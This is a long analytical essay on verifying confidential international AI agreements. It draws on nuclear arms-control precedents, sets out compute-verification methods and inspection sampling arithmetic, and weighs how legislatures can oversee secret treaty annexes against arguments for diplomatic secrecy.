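A legislator can have the complete, genuine annex and understand every clause without knowing whether the states comply with it. State A's government wants to know whether State B is keeping its commitments. State A's legislature wants to know that too, but it also needs to know whether its own government is keeping State A's commitments.

Nearly all the research is about verification, which means how one government can convince another that it is keeping a commitment. Inspectors report to a ministry, which decides what to pass on to the legislature. The outsiders who know most about State A's conduct may be State B's inspectors, who report to State B. A foreign government could therefore know more about State A's compliance than State A's own legislators do.

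### Inspecting something secret

Arms inspectors often have to confirm a fact about a site or a weapon without learning its secrets. The simplest method is managed access, in which the host admits inspectors but limits what they can see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, or let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. It must also make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

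At a data centre, the host could cover the screens while inspectors counted the racks of chips and read the power meter. That would be enough to check a rule about the size of sites, but not a rule about which models the host trains, because the chips look the same from outside whatever they are computing.

An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. For example, a sealed machine might measure the radiation from a warhead, compare it with an agreed value and light a green or red lamp. The host will worry that the machine secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector will worry that the host has rigged it to show green whatever it measures. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection systems much more complex and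 hard for either side to trust.

Past nuclear negotiations mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science*, negotiators had not dealt with verifying the warheads themselves, partly because inspection might expose classified information.

### The warhead test

The same three researchers proposed a test that never records the secret. In Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the inspector wants to know whether an item is identical to a reference item that both sides accept as a genuine warhead. Technicians fire neutrons through each item at an array of detectors, where the neutrons leave tiny bubbles. Fewer neutrons get through the denser parts, so the bubble counts form a picture of the inside, rather like an X-ray, and this picture is what must stay secret.

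Before the test, the host privately loads each array with bubbles in the negative of the picture. Suppose every detector should end up with 5,000 bubbles, and a genuine warhead lets 1,800 neutrons register in one of them. The host loads that detector with 3,200 bubbles. After the test, it and every other detector in the array hold about 5,000, so the inspector sees a uniform result that reveals nothing about the design. If the second item is a fake that lets 2,600 neutrons through at that point, the detector ends up with 5,800 and the inspector sees that something is wrong.

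The host could cheat by loading one array to suit the fake, so once the host has loaded both arrays, the inspector decides at random which goes behind which item. Half the time, the doctored array ends up behind the genuine warhead and gives the wrong counts. A cheating host would survive five rounds only about 3 per cent of the time. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

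Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) call this template matching. If the template, or reference item, is itself a fake, identical fakes will pass. Inspectors could reduce that risk by choosing a deployed missile and taking the reference item from it, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

The 2014 result was based on calculations of what the detectors would record if someone had removed material from a warhead. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe and colleagues (2016) used real detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes another method that scrambles the measurement physically, without electronics or software that either side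 might tamper with. Both papers treat inspecting actual warheads as a future use.

The warhead test would be difficult to copy for AI because most AI rules provide no template to compare a model against. An inspector usually wants to know whether a model stayed under a limit or passed a safety test, and comparing it with another model would not settle that. But the test's order of events is useful for AI too, because the host must commit to its evidence before the inspector chooses at random what to check.

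### What inspectors would check in an AI agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into four questions. Did the state describe its declared computing accurately? Did that computing follow the rules? Did the state also do undeclared work in its known data centres? Does it have secret data centres?

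Under the invented agreement, State B could cheat at any of these points. It could report half the operations it used to train a model, so that the model seemed to fall below the testing threshold. It could declare a model honestly but never test it, or train a secret one at a declared site. It could also build a forty-first site and leave it off the list. A cheating state would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect, so Baker and colleagues judge an inspection scheme to be about as strong as its weakest check.

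Inspectors could look for hidden data centres by taking random samples of AI chips and checking where each one was and who owned it, from the factory until its destruction. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews chip tracking, on-site inspection and export controls for this purpose. It considers only whether the methods would work technically, not legal or sovereignty disputes, and it omits the graphics chips in consumer computers. Leaving these out could matter, because Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) report in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the most powerful consumer chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

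Governments may hesitate to tell each other where their chips are. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, even though such a list could help an enemy choose targets.

At a known data centre, inspectors could compare the work the chips did with the work the state declared. Suppose State B has a site with 100,000 chips as fast as those in the earlier example, which could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If State B declares training runs that add up to 2 × 10²⁶, the difference is larger than the 10²⁶ threshold for testing, and either many chips stood idle or State B trained something it did not declare.

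A power meter would help inspectors tell whether chips are busy, because busy chips draw more electricity. But if their estimate of the operations performed could be wrong by 10 per cent, State B could hide about 3 × 10²⁵ operations at that site. Four such sites could together hide a run above the threshold. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that developers will be able to train one model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency.

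Inspectors could also attach network taps, which log a sample of the data passing between chips, and check whether the sample fits the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a device. The design is still schematic, and the paper does not address hidden data centres.

### Re-running part of the work

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. Developers save copies of a model during training. The inspectors would randomly choose some stretches between these copies, re-run them on computers they trust and see whether they got roughly the same result. They could not expect an exact match, because small differences in how chips calculate can change the result slightly.

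Suppose State B divides its record into 1,000 stretches and has faked 100 of them. If the inspectors re-ran 20, they would have about an 88 per cent chance of choosing at least one fake, using only 2 per cent of the original computing. If State B had faked only one, the chance would be 2 per cent. The method is much better at exposing widespread fakery than a small lie. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might construct a false record that passes the re-run, so inspectors would need further tests for forgery.

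These checks would require access to models and data that State B wants to keep secret. One option is a small computing centre that each side secures against the other. The inspecting state would supply and run the computers in an inner room. State B would control the outer room, block radio signals and search the operators as they left. The centre would act as a very large information barrier, able to take in large amounts of data but releasing only the verdict.

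Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the two states would build, maintain and guard together. State B's own computers would produce cryptographic commitments to the code and data they used. State B would later bring the originals to the neutral centre, where the commitments would show whether it had swapped anything. The centre would then run State A's tests and give both governments only the results. The two states could also use the building for joint safety testing, since State B would not see the test questions and State A would not see the model.

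One clear advantage of software over a human inspector is that both sides can read the program line by line beforehand and make sure it will not store or transmit anything except the agreed result (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*).

### What exists and what needs development

Parts of this already work on a small scale. OpenMined, a non-profit, ran a demonstration with Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic, in which the participants inspected the code together and then ran it on their private data without revealing that data to one another. They used confidential computing, the commercial name for the protected hardware described in the previous section. Harack thinks that regulators could use this approach at scale today for commercial models, but that it might be "foolhardy" to expect it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

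The security record supports his caution. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million high-end AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

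| Method | What exists | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering | All have precedents, and governments could start quickly | Evidence that they work when the people involved are loyal or afraid |
| Confidential computing | Available on leading AI chips and tried in a pilot | Protection against attack by a major power |
| Network taps and power sensors | The basic technology and some designs | Devices that both sides have inspected, and reliable ways to interpret the data |
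| Partial re-runs | Published research methods | Tests that catch forged records |
| Neutral data centre | A concept | A detailed plan, a location and construction |

Methods that rely on people are the most ready to use, but they work better in some countries than in others. An engineer in a country with a free press and independent courts can report a violation at less risk than one whose employer answers to the security services. Similar methods might help with agreements that limit AI research itself, which can leave few physical traces. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods for checking such limits, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and cautions that some are not ready and others may be undesirable.

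The two 2025 reports differ somewhat on how soon the technical methods could be ready. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work, but say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are uncertain. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every obstacle they identified, but expect states could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. The shorter estimate seems optimistic for two rival governments, which would have to agree on a device and let each other's technicians examine it before installing it.

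Harack and colleagues also consider rules on what data centres compute unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They consider agreements to share knowledge about AI risks verifiable now, as long as the government sharing the knowledge can accept that the other may misuse it. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected between Washington and Beijing would be an agreement of this second kind.

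They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI probably has the same difficulty. An inspector might confirm that a command system has an approval button, but would struggle to find out whether an officer who pressed it during a battle had considered the machine's recommendation or simply accepted it.

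### How many sites to visit

Inspectors can rarely visit every site, so they need to know how likely a sample is to include one that is breaking the rules. Suppose 2 of 40 declared data centres are in breach, and inspectors visit 10 at random. The chance that they leave out the first offending site is 30 in 40. If they do, the chance that they also leave out the second is 29 in 39. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 56 per cent that they miss both, and so about 44 per cent that they visit at least one. With 20 visits, the chance of visiting at least one rises to about 76 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, they would need 31 visits, more than three quarters of the list.

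This calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit an offending site. If they notice it only half the time, 10 visits give them about a 24 per cent chance of finding a violation. The calculation also assumes that State B cannot predict or influence the choice of sites, and cannot remove evidence between the announcement and the visit.

The calculation also assumes that the list of 40 sites is complete, but State B could hide its violations at an undeclared site. A government that claimed a 76 per cent detection rate based on 20 visits would therefore mislead its legislature unless it also had a good way to look for undeclared sites.

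Inspectors can improve their chances of finding a violation without making more visits each year. If the same two sites keep breaking the rules, inspectors who visit 10 sites each year, chosen at random each time, have about an 83 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the two within three years. State A's inspectors could also leave their own country's 22 sites to others and visit only the 18 in State B. If both violating sites were there, 10 random visits would give an 82 per cent chance of reaching at least one.

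The annual approach may be too slow for AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement between two rival countries to pause frontier development. In the model, they can sustain the pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. But available computing keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. A sampling plan that was adequate in the first year might be too slow by the third.

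### Money for verification research

Members of Congress have begun to ask for work on these problems. In September 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives published H.R. 5300, a bill that included a study of "verification frameworks" for advanced AI. The following year, the House Appropriations Committee drafted a fiscal 2027 budget for the State Department and related programmes. According to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities*, the committee planned in it to fund an initiative that would lead to "verification approaches for potential international agreements".

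The committee sent its bill, *H.R. 8595* (2026), to the full House on 30 April 2026. Congress later passed a stopgap spending law for fiscal 2027, which LegiList records as Public Law 119-103. Congress usually passes such a law when it has not finished the regular spending bills, so at that point the committee's support for the research did not guarantee any money.

Other proposals would help indirectly. In August 2026, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner announced a bill that would require the secretaries of commerce and state to assess China's AI chips, data centres and computing capacity every year for three years, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). Congress could compare these assessments with any list of sites that China declared under a future agreement. The executive branch would produce the assessments, but it would not have to rely on what China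 chose to declare.

Congress has been more willing to fund tests of AI models than checks on agreements. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before the House would raise that to $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. Better tests would help inspectors decide whether a declared model was dangerous, but wouldn't help them find out whether a state had declared all its models.

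### What reaches the legislature

Inspections help legislators only if the results reach them. The executive could send them a compliance report in the form that auditors use, with a short public part and a classified annex on the test results, the sites visited and any disputes. Legislators would again face the limits of the reading room, but they could read about what happened as well as what the parties promised.

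The U.S. Congress already uses secret annexes in its own laws. According to its explanatory statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the Act incorporates a classified schedule of authorisations, which has "the status of law". The public can see that the schedule exists but not what it authorises. Congress could handle a confidential AI agreement similarly, with a public law that requires regular compliance reports and a classified annex that lists the clauses each report must cover. Legislators could then demand an answer about a secret clause without revealing it.

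A legislature can also require a certification, which is a statement signed by a named official that a particular condition is met. It could, for example, release money for joint testing only after the foreign minister of State A had certified that State B let inspectors into every site they chose. This makes one person responsible for the statement and makes funding depend on it. But the minister has strong reasons to sign, because a refusal would stop the programme and offend the partner. A certification also leaves out any doubts about the evidence, so legislators could ask for the facts behind it, such as how many visits State B delayed or refused.

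Closed briefings are quicker and let legislators ask questions, but if nobody keeps a record, a legislator cannot later prove what officials said. A training run above the threshold may take only a month, so if the executive reported only once a year, legislators might hear about a secret run 11 months after it ended. Legislators could require a briefing within 10 days of any suspected violation and a written account afterwards.

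Much of what inspectors find will be ambiguous. A site may draw more power than expected because State B is training an undeclared model, or because its cooling system works badly. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand more intrusive checks, and eventually seek a temporary shutdown or impose partial penalties. An executive that wanted to avoid a quarrel could stay at the first stage for years and report truthfully that it had not established a violation. Legislators should therefore ask how many requests for explanation remain open and how old each one is.

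State A's legislators would learn little from any of this about their own government, because it would be reporting on itself. State B's inspectors would have better evidence about the 22 sites in State A. The two governments could agree to send every inspection report to overseers on both sides, so that State A's legislators would learn what State B's inspectors had found in their country. If State B objected that the reports would reveal what its inspectors can and cannot detect, it could share their conclusions without describing their methods.

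### What "compliant" means when the standard is secret

If State A's government announces that State B is complying with a confidential annex, the public learns that State B has supposedly met some standard, but not how demanding that standard is. It might be as weak as the 50-question test described earlier.

The governments could also change the standard without outsiders noticing. Suppose State B violates the annex's 100-megawatt threshold by failing to declare a new site that draws 120 megawatts on average. The two governments might quietly settle the matter by raising the threshold to 150 megawatts. State A could then announce that State B was compliant, just as it had the year before. If the governments published a new cryptographic commitment whenever they amended the annex, outsiders would at least know that the text had changed between the two announcements.

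Readers also cannot tell how thoroughly inspectors checked State B unless the government states its level of assurance, as an auditor would. A government might also call a partner compliant for political reasons, such as to avoid exposing a spy or disrupting a trade negotiation. A finding of "non-compliant" is usually more informative, because a government has less reason to announce that its own agreement is failing. However, a government that wanted to leave the agreement might exaggerate a minor violation.

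The executive could make the finding more useful without publishing the standard. It could name the obligations it had assessed and the period covered, and say whether the parties had changed the annex since the last report. It could also give the number of sites that inspectors visited, how they chose them, and how often State B refused access. If the executive reported that inspectors had visited 10 of 40 declared sites, chosen at random, readers could work out that two offending sites would more likely than not both have escaped a visit. Publishing these figures would hardly help State B to cheat, because it already knows how many visits it received.

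## Whether secrecy and democratic control can be reconciled

Registers, reading rooms, audits and inspections let a few people check an agreement that everyone else may not read. A government that says these checks are enough for a democracy assumes that it can safely make or keep some agreements only in secret. It also assumes that it can limit the secrecy to details, so that the public still knows the agreement exists and what it is for, and that a few overseers can judge those details on the public's behalf.

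The argument that secrecy and democratic control can be reconciled depends on three conditions. Publishing the text must be unsafe, since a government that could safely publish it should. Voters must know that the agreement exists, or they cannot ask who is overseeing it. And the overseers must be adequate substitutes for the public, because otherwise the executive is in effect checking itself.

### Whether some agreements need secrecy

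President Woodrow Wilson opposed secret treaties. In January 1918, the first of his Fourteen Points called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Governments had used secret treaties during the First World War to lure other states into the fighting and to divide the spoils in advance, according to Deeks's *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (2017). Donaldson's *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (2017) says Wilson also contributed the rule in the League of Nations Covenant that no treaty would bind its parties until they registered it.

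Governments tested the rule within a year. In September 1920, France and Belgium reached a military accord. The League published the letters in which they approved it, but not the accord itself. Eric Drummond, who headed the League's secretariat, concluded that he would have to take the two governments' word that the accord contained nothing contrary to the Covenant. The British Treasury was worried about its own arrangements, some of which it had not disclosed even to Parliament. Donaldson traces how secret treaties persisted over the following century, including in liberal democracies. Their persistence shows that democratic governments find secrecy useful, but not that they need it.

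Deeks, a law professor who later advised the White House, defends some secret agreements. She estimates that the United States concludes about a dozen legally binding ones a year, and suspects that there are many more non-binding ones. She gives five reasons why states keep agreements secret. Disclosure might defeat the agreement's purpose, as when two states share intelligence from a secret source. The parties may be willing to speak frankly only in private, for example about their nuclear weapons. A partner may want to protect its pride or hide a weakness. The last two reasons, which Deeks finds more troubling, are that the public might object and that the agreement might be illegal.

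Only the first two reasons come close to showing that secrecy is necessary. A partner's pride may be an obstacle to a deal, but the partner is often hiding the agreement from its own citizens, and a government that agrees to secrecy is helping it avoid scrutiny at home.

Deeks also examined the American secret commitments that have come to light and found that most were consistent with the United Nations Charter and many aimed to strengthen self-defence or reduce the risk of war. Her finding counts against the suspicion that governments mainly hide wrongdoing, but she acknowledges that many secret commitments have never surfaced. The known ones may not be typical. Leakers and journalists look for scandals, which would make the known agreements worse than the rest, while officials prefer to release harmless ones, which would make them better. Voters might also reject an agreement that respects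 the Charter, such as a secret promise to ease chip exports, which would probably break no rule of international law.

Privacy may also make negotiators more willing to compromise. Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) accepts that open talks may help people hold officials accountable, and uses a game-theoretic model to examine the drawbacks. A negotiator whom voters are watching may refuse a reasonable compromise to look loyal. In the related model in Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, each side sends an agent to bargain for it without knowing how skilled the agent is. If the agents' employers watch the whole negotiation, the less skilled agents bargain more aggressively than they would behind closed doors, because they want to seem more skilled than they are.

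In the closed-door version of that model, however, the employers still see the final outcome. The argument therefore supports keeping negotiations secret, but not the resulting agreement. Governments did this with the Pacific trade agreement, keeping the draft secret but publishing the final text.

Private deals can also hurt people outside the negotiations. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that when governments settled trade disputes through private talks at the World Trade Organization, privacy let them make deals that harmed other states. Two large AI powers could do the same, for instance by agreeing on a testing rule that their own developers already met and that developers elsewhere could not afford to follow.

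### When inspection reveals too much

Research on arms control supplies a stronger argument for secrecy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an inspector who can see whether a state is arming can often see its weak points as well. They use this to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons, even though an arms race is expensive for both sides and inspectors could catch a state that broke the limits.

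In their model, State A monitors and State B may arm in secret. State B keeps the deal only if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Leaving aside the way people value the future less than the present, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that State A detects a round that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward State A can offer for compliance, which State B loses if State A finds out. G is what State B gains from the new weapons compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying.

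Suppose that λ is 10 per cent, S is worth 20, G is worth 60 and k is 1. The right side comes to 5 and the left side to 2 + 18τ, so State A needs a detection chance of at least one in six, or about 17 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. The deal must also meet a security requirement, because closer monitoring gives State A a greater military advantage, and at some point State A would gain more by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. If State B can safely allow monitoring that detects 40 per cent of attempts, the two can agree on any detection chance between 17 and 40 per cent. If it can allow only 10 per cent, no deal is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

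Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by then and had suspended its programmes by 1996. But the inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that guarded him. At the time, the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

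Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count. They did not agree to limit air and ground forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses. These arms races and the Cold War together account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics.

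The trade-off is milder when what is being limited is large and hard to disguise. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, which inspectors can check by visiting a few big plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, work that could be done quickly at any of many military bases. A rule on the size of data centres probably resembles the first ban, while a rule on what a military may do with a finished model is closer to the second.

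These arguments concern what rival states show each other. They justify limits on what State A's inspectors may see in State B, and on publishing the inspectors' reports, which State B's other rivals would read. But they are not a reason to hide the agreement's terms from State A's own legislature.

Information about violations raises a similar difficulty. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments often want to reveal that another state has broken the rules, but keep quiet to protect the source. An international body can help if it can receive, analyse and act on the intelligence without circulating it widely. A state with a secret photograph of the forty-first data centre could then report the site without revealing what its satellites can see.

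Carnegie and Carson go further in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of nuclear non-proliferation. They argue that publicising violations can weaken the rules, because it reveals how common violations are and makes each one look more threatening to other states. Enforcers who understand this publicise violations selectively. This may preserve an agreement, but the officials who choose what to publicise usually also want to show that their agreement works. Overseers therefore need to see the violations that the government chose not to publicise.

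The first premise is therefore well supported for particular facts, such as a source, a weak point or an unfinished bargaining position, but much less so for whole agreements.

### Keeping the details secret but not the agreement

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) distinguishes two kinds of government secret. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence. Pozen took the terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who applied them to private disputes. For example, a boss's meeting about an employee is a shallow secret if she knows it took place but not what was said, and a deep one if she has no idea it took place.

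Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The invented agreement between State A and State B contains an example of each kind.

| Measure | The confidential annex, which the public text mentions | The undisclosed letter that lets State B stop testing |
|---|---|---|
| How many know there is a secret | Anyone who reads the main text | A few officials |
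| What sorts of people | Legislators of all parties, journalists, companies | Colleagues in one ministry and their counterparts in State B |
| How much outsiders know | That it covers test methods and data centres | Nothing |
| When they learn | On signing day | Perhaps never |

The difference matters because people who know that something is missing can decide whether to look for it. It also matters what kinds of people know the secret. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers would hardly change the number of people who know, but it might stop the plot, because the lawyers' main job is to enforce the law.

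In practice, officials can keep agreements as shallow secrets, disclosing basic facts about them but not their texts. In *New Evidence of Secret International Agreements*, Scoville (2020) describes asking the State Department for everything about its classified agreements except their texts. The department sent him a table of 61 agreements from 1994 to early 2018, including one with Oman from 2017. The table named the partners, including Israel in eight cases and Japan in seven, and gave each agreement's general subject, which was defence in 95 per cent of cases. The department evidently judged that releasing these facts would not harm national security.

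The same table may omit most secret agreements. The department declined to give information on agreements whose existence is classified, and it could not list any that other agencies had failed to send it. If the United States concludes about a dozen secret binding agreements a year, it would have made nearly 290 over those 24 years, and the table shows about a fifth of them. For 2004 to 2014, the table shows nine out of roughly 130. Scoville notes that the philosopher Christopher Kutz expected secret agreements to increase with the war on terror, yet the disclosed number falls to zero at about that time. One explanation is that officials began to classify the existence of agreements as well as their contents. The second premise therefore describes something governments can do but the United States may often fail to do.

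A government can also satisfy the premise in name only. Pozen admits that whether a secret counts as deep depends on how broadly one describes it. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was building an atomic bomb. Today, the public knows that Washington and Beijing discuss AI. If either had secretly traded a chip restriction for a promise on testing, officials could claim that everyone already knew about "cooperation on AI". The public description should therefore be specific enough that people can tell what kind of obligation their country has taken on. It could name the partner and the subject, say whether the agreement is binding, list the types of duty on each side, and state whether the government gave anything in return.

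The political philosopher Dennis Thompson adds that citizens should know the rules under which officials keep secrets, and be able to argue about them, even if they may not know a particular secret. Pozen adopts this requirement under the name of second-order publicity. For example, a law could allow the government to withhold only test questions and the addresses of data centres from a published agreement. Voters could then judge the rule without seeing the questions or addresses. They could still be surprised, since people may approve a general power to keep military secrets without imagining how officials will use it.

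### The missiles in Turkey

The hardest case for both ideas is a secret promise that may have helped prevent a nuclear war. In October 1962, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. On 27 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey in return. That evening the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months, but that his brother, the president, could not say so in public. When the Soviets tried to put the understanding into a letter, Robert Kennedy gave the letter back. The last missiles left Turkey in April 1963.

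President Kennedy had serious reasons to keep secret his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. If the trade had been public, NATO allies would have seen that Washington might bargain away their defences under pressure, and Congress could have turned against the settlement while Soviet missiles were still in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much the promise achieved, because Khrushchev may have decided to withdraw his missiles before he heard of it. But Kennedy could not know whether he had, and few people would have wanted him to risk war in order to make the trade public.

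The promise was a very deep secret by Pozen's first two measures. Fewer than ten advisers, all close to the president, knew of it, and the vice president did not. But outsiders had good clues, because they had heard Khrushchev's demand and later saw the missiles removed. Early in 1963, a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk to confirm that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the Cuban settlement, and Rusk did. These clues would have made the secret fairly shallow if officials had simply refused to discuss it, but their lies made it deep again.

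Thompson's requirement gives a less obvious result. In 1960, say, Congress could have passed a public rule allowing a president to make an urgent secret promise when war was close, provided that he told a few congressional leaders within days and published it within a few years. The promise about Turkey would have complied, but Rusk's answer would not have. However, the rule would have made the secret harder to keep, because after every crisis allies and opponents would have asked whether the president had used it, and a refusal to answer would have looked like a yes. A government that wants its denials to be believed therefore has a reason to oppose such a rule, and voters have the same reason to want one.

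The secrecy also lasted far longer than the danger. Protecting the settlement required a few months of it, or perhaps a few years for the sake of the alliance. But Theodore Sorensen, who had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, did not acknowledge until 1989 that he had obscured how explicit the deal was. For more than 25 years, many Americans had believed that firmness alone made Khrushchev back down, and later leaders could draw the wrong lesson about how to handle a nuclear rival.

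### Whether overseers can stand in for the public

If Kennedy had told a committee about his promise, voters would have had to trust that committee. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that voters could have good reason to do so. Overseers depend on the executive for much of what they know. Even well-informed overseers work in secret, so the public cannot tell a careful committee from a lazy or complicit one. Sagar concludes that unauthorised disclosures remain an important check on the abuse of secrecy, despite their dangers. The evidence on who leaks is poor, as the account of reading rooms showed, and a leaker decides alone what the public should learn.

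Voters cannot read a confidential annex, so they have to rely on what its overseers tell them. The usual reply is that voters delegate many other judgements to representatives and do not read every budget line. But a voter who suspects a problem with a budget line can look it up and ask an economist or an opposition party about it.

Overseers who object to a secret programme may be unable to say why in public. After a briefing on a secret surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was not allowed to consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it only in December 2005, after the press had exposed the programme. In May 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government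 had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents on the bulk collection of phone records.

Wyden's warning made the secret a little shallower, since anyone listening knew there was an interpretation to worry about. It had little effect because voters could not judge whether he was right. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, but colleagues would punish a member who revealed the secret, and that member would probably lose access to further secrets.

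A legislature can give members who object to a confidential agreement an authorized way to make their concerns public. Since 1976, US Senate rules have let the Intelligence Committee vote to disclose classified information. If the president objects in writing within five days, the committee can take the matter to the full Senate. For an AI agreement, a committee could also publish how many members approved the annex and which kind of clause the others opposed. For example, disclosing that six of 15 members objected to the terms for leaving the agreement would alert voters to a real problem without giving State B's rivals useful information. Someone other than the ministry that negotiated the annex should decide whether the statement is safe to publish.

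Closed oversight may still improve decisions even if voters never hear of it. Deeks (2019), in *Secret Reason-Giving*, argues that officials who must give reasons for a decision, even in secret, make better decisions and accept more limits on their actions. She describes this as a modest check. An official who has to explain in writing to a committee why State B may stop testing on a month's notice might realise that the clause is hard to defend. The check is weaker if the committee usually accepts whatever reasons it receives. *Secret Law* (2018) describes Congress as "almost entirely quiescent" about the government's use of secret law. The article proposes limiting the practice through a general statute and having courts reject secret law unless Congress has clearly authorised it.

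In his work on secret law, Kutz argues that publicity has a value beyond preventing abuse, because citizens who cannot know their own law cannot know what kind of state they belong to. This objection to secrecy would remain even if every overseer were diligent. It applies most strongly to rules that govern people's conduct or commit the whole country, and has little force against keeping a street address secret.

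Voters may object to secrecy less than theorists do. In *Why So Secretive?* (2020), the political scientist Rachel Myrick reports survey experiments on American attitudes to secrecy in foreign policy. People disliked secrecy in principle but cared more about whether a policy succeeded. This helps explain why governments rarely lose much support for keeping a policy secret if it succeeds.

Survey approval of a successful secret operation is weak evidence that the public would accept a confidential AI agreement. Survey respondents learn of the secret and its result together, whereas nobody may ever know whether an AI agreement prevented a disaster. A single operation is also easier to judge than a rule that lasts for years and burdens some people more than others. Finally, an overseer is supposed to consent on the public's behalf beforehand, which differs from approving after a success.

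### Four kinds of secret in an AI agreement

The three premises fit some parts of an AI agreement much better than others.

| Part of the agreement | Case for secrecy | What the public could have at once | When secrecy should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Strong for the questions and for unfixed weaknesses | Subjects tested, number of questions and pass mark | When a question leaves use or a weakness is fixed, unless the text itself is dangerous |
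| Thresholds | Weak | The numbers and how to calculate them | Before the rule applies |
| Site lists | Moderate, and stronger for military sites | Number of sites and their total power in each country | When a site closes or its location becomes public |
| Political concessions | Weak, except briefly in a crisis | That a trade took place and what it concerned | On a fixed date, before the next election if possible |

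Governments could easily hide too much about their test methods. The questions need to stay secret, but publishing the number of questions and the pass mark would reveal little. If the governments published those for the 50-question test described earlier, university statisticians could quickly point out how weak it was. The governments could also replace a fifth of the questions each year, so that each was out of use within five years, and release the old ones, except any that would teach readers how to make a weapon.

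A developer cannot obey a threshold that it does not know. Developers and the officials who supervise them would have to be told the number, so it would not stay secret for long. Pozen doubts for a similar reason that secret laws are often very deep secrets. In its study of secret law, the Brennan Center, a research institute in New York, treats a secret rule as worse than secrecy about how officials carry out a rule. A government could apply this distinction if it feared that developers would train models just below a published threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It could publish the threshold but keep secret the lower figure at which its inspectors start to ask questions.

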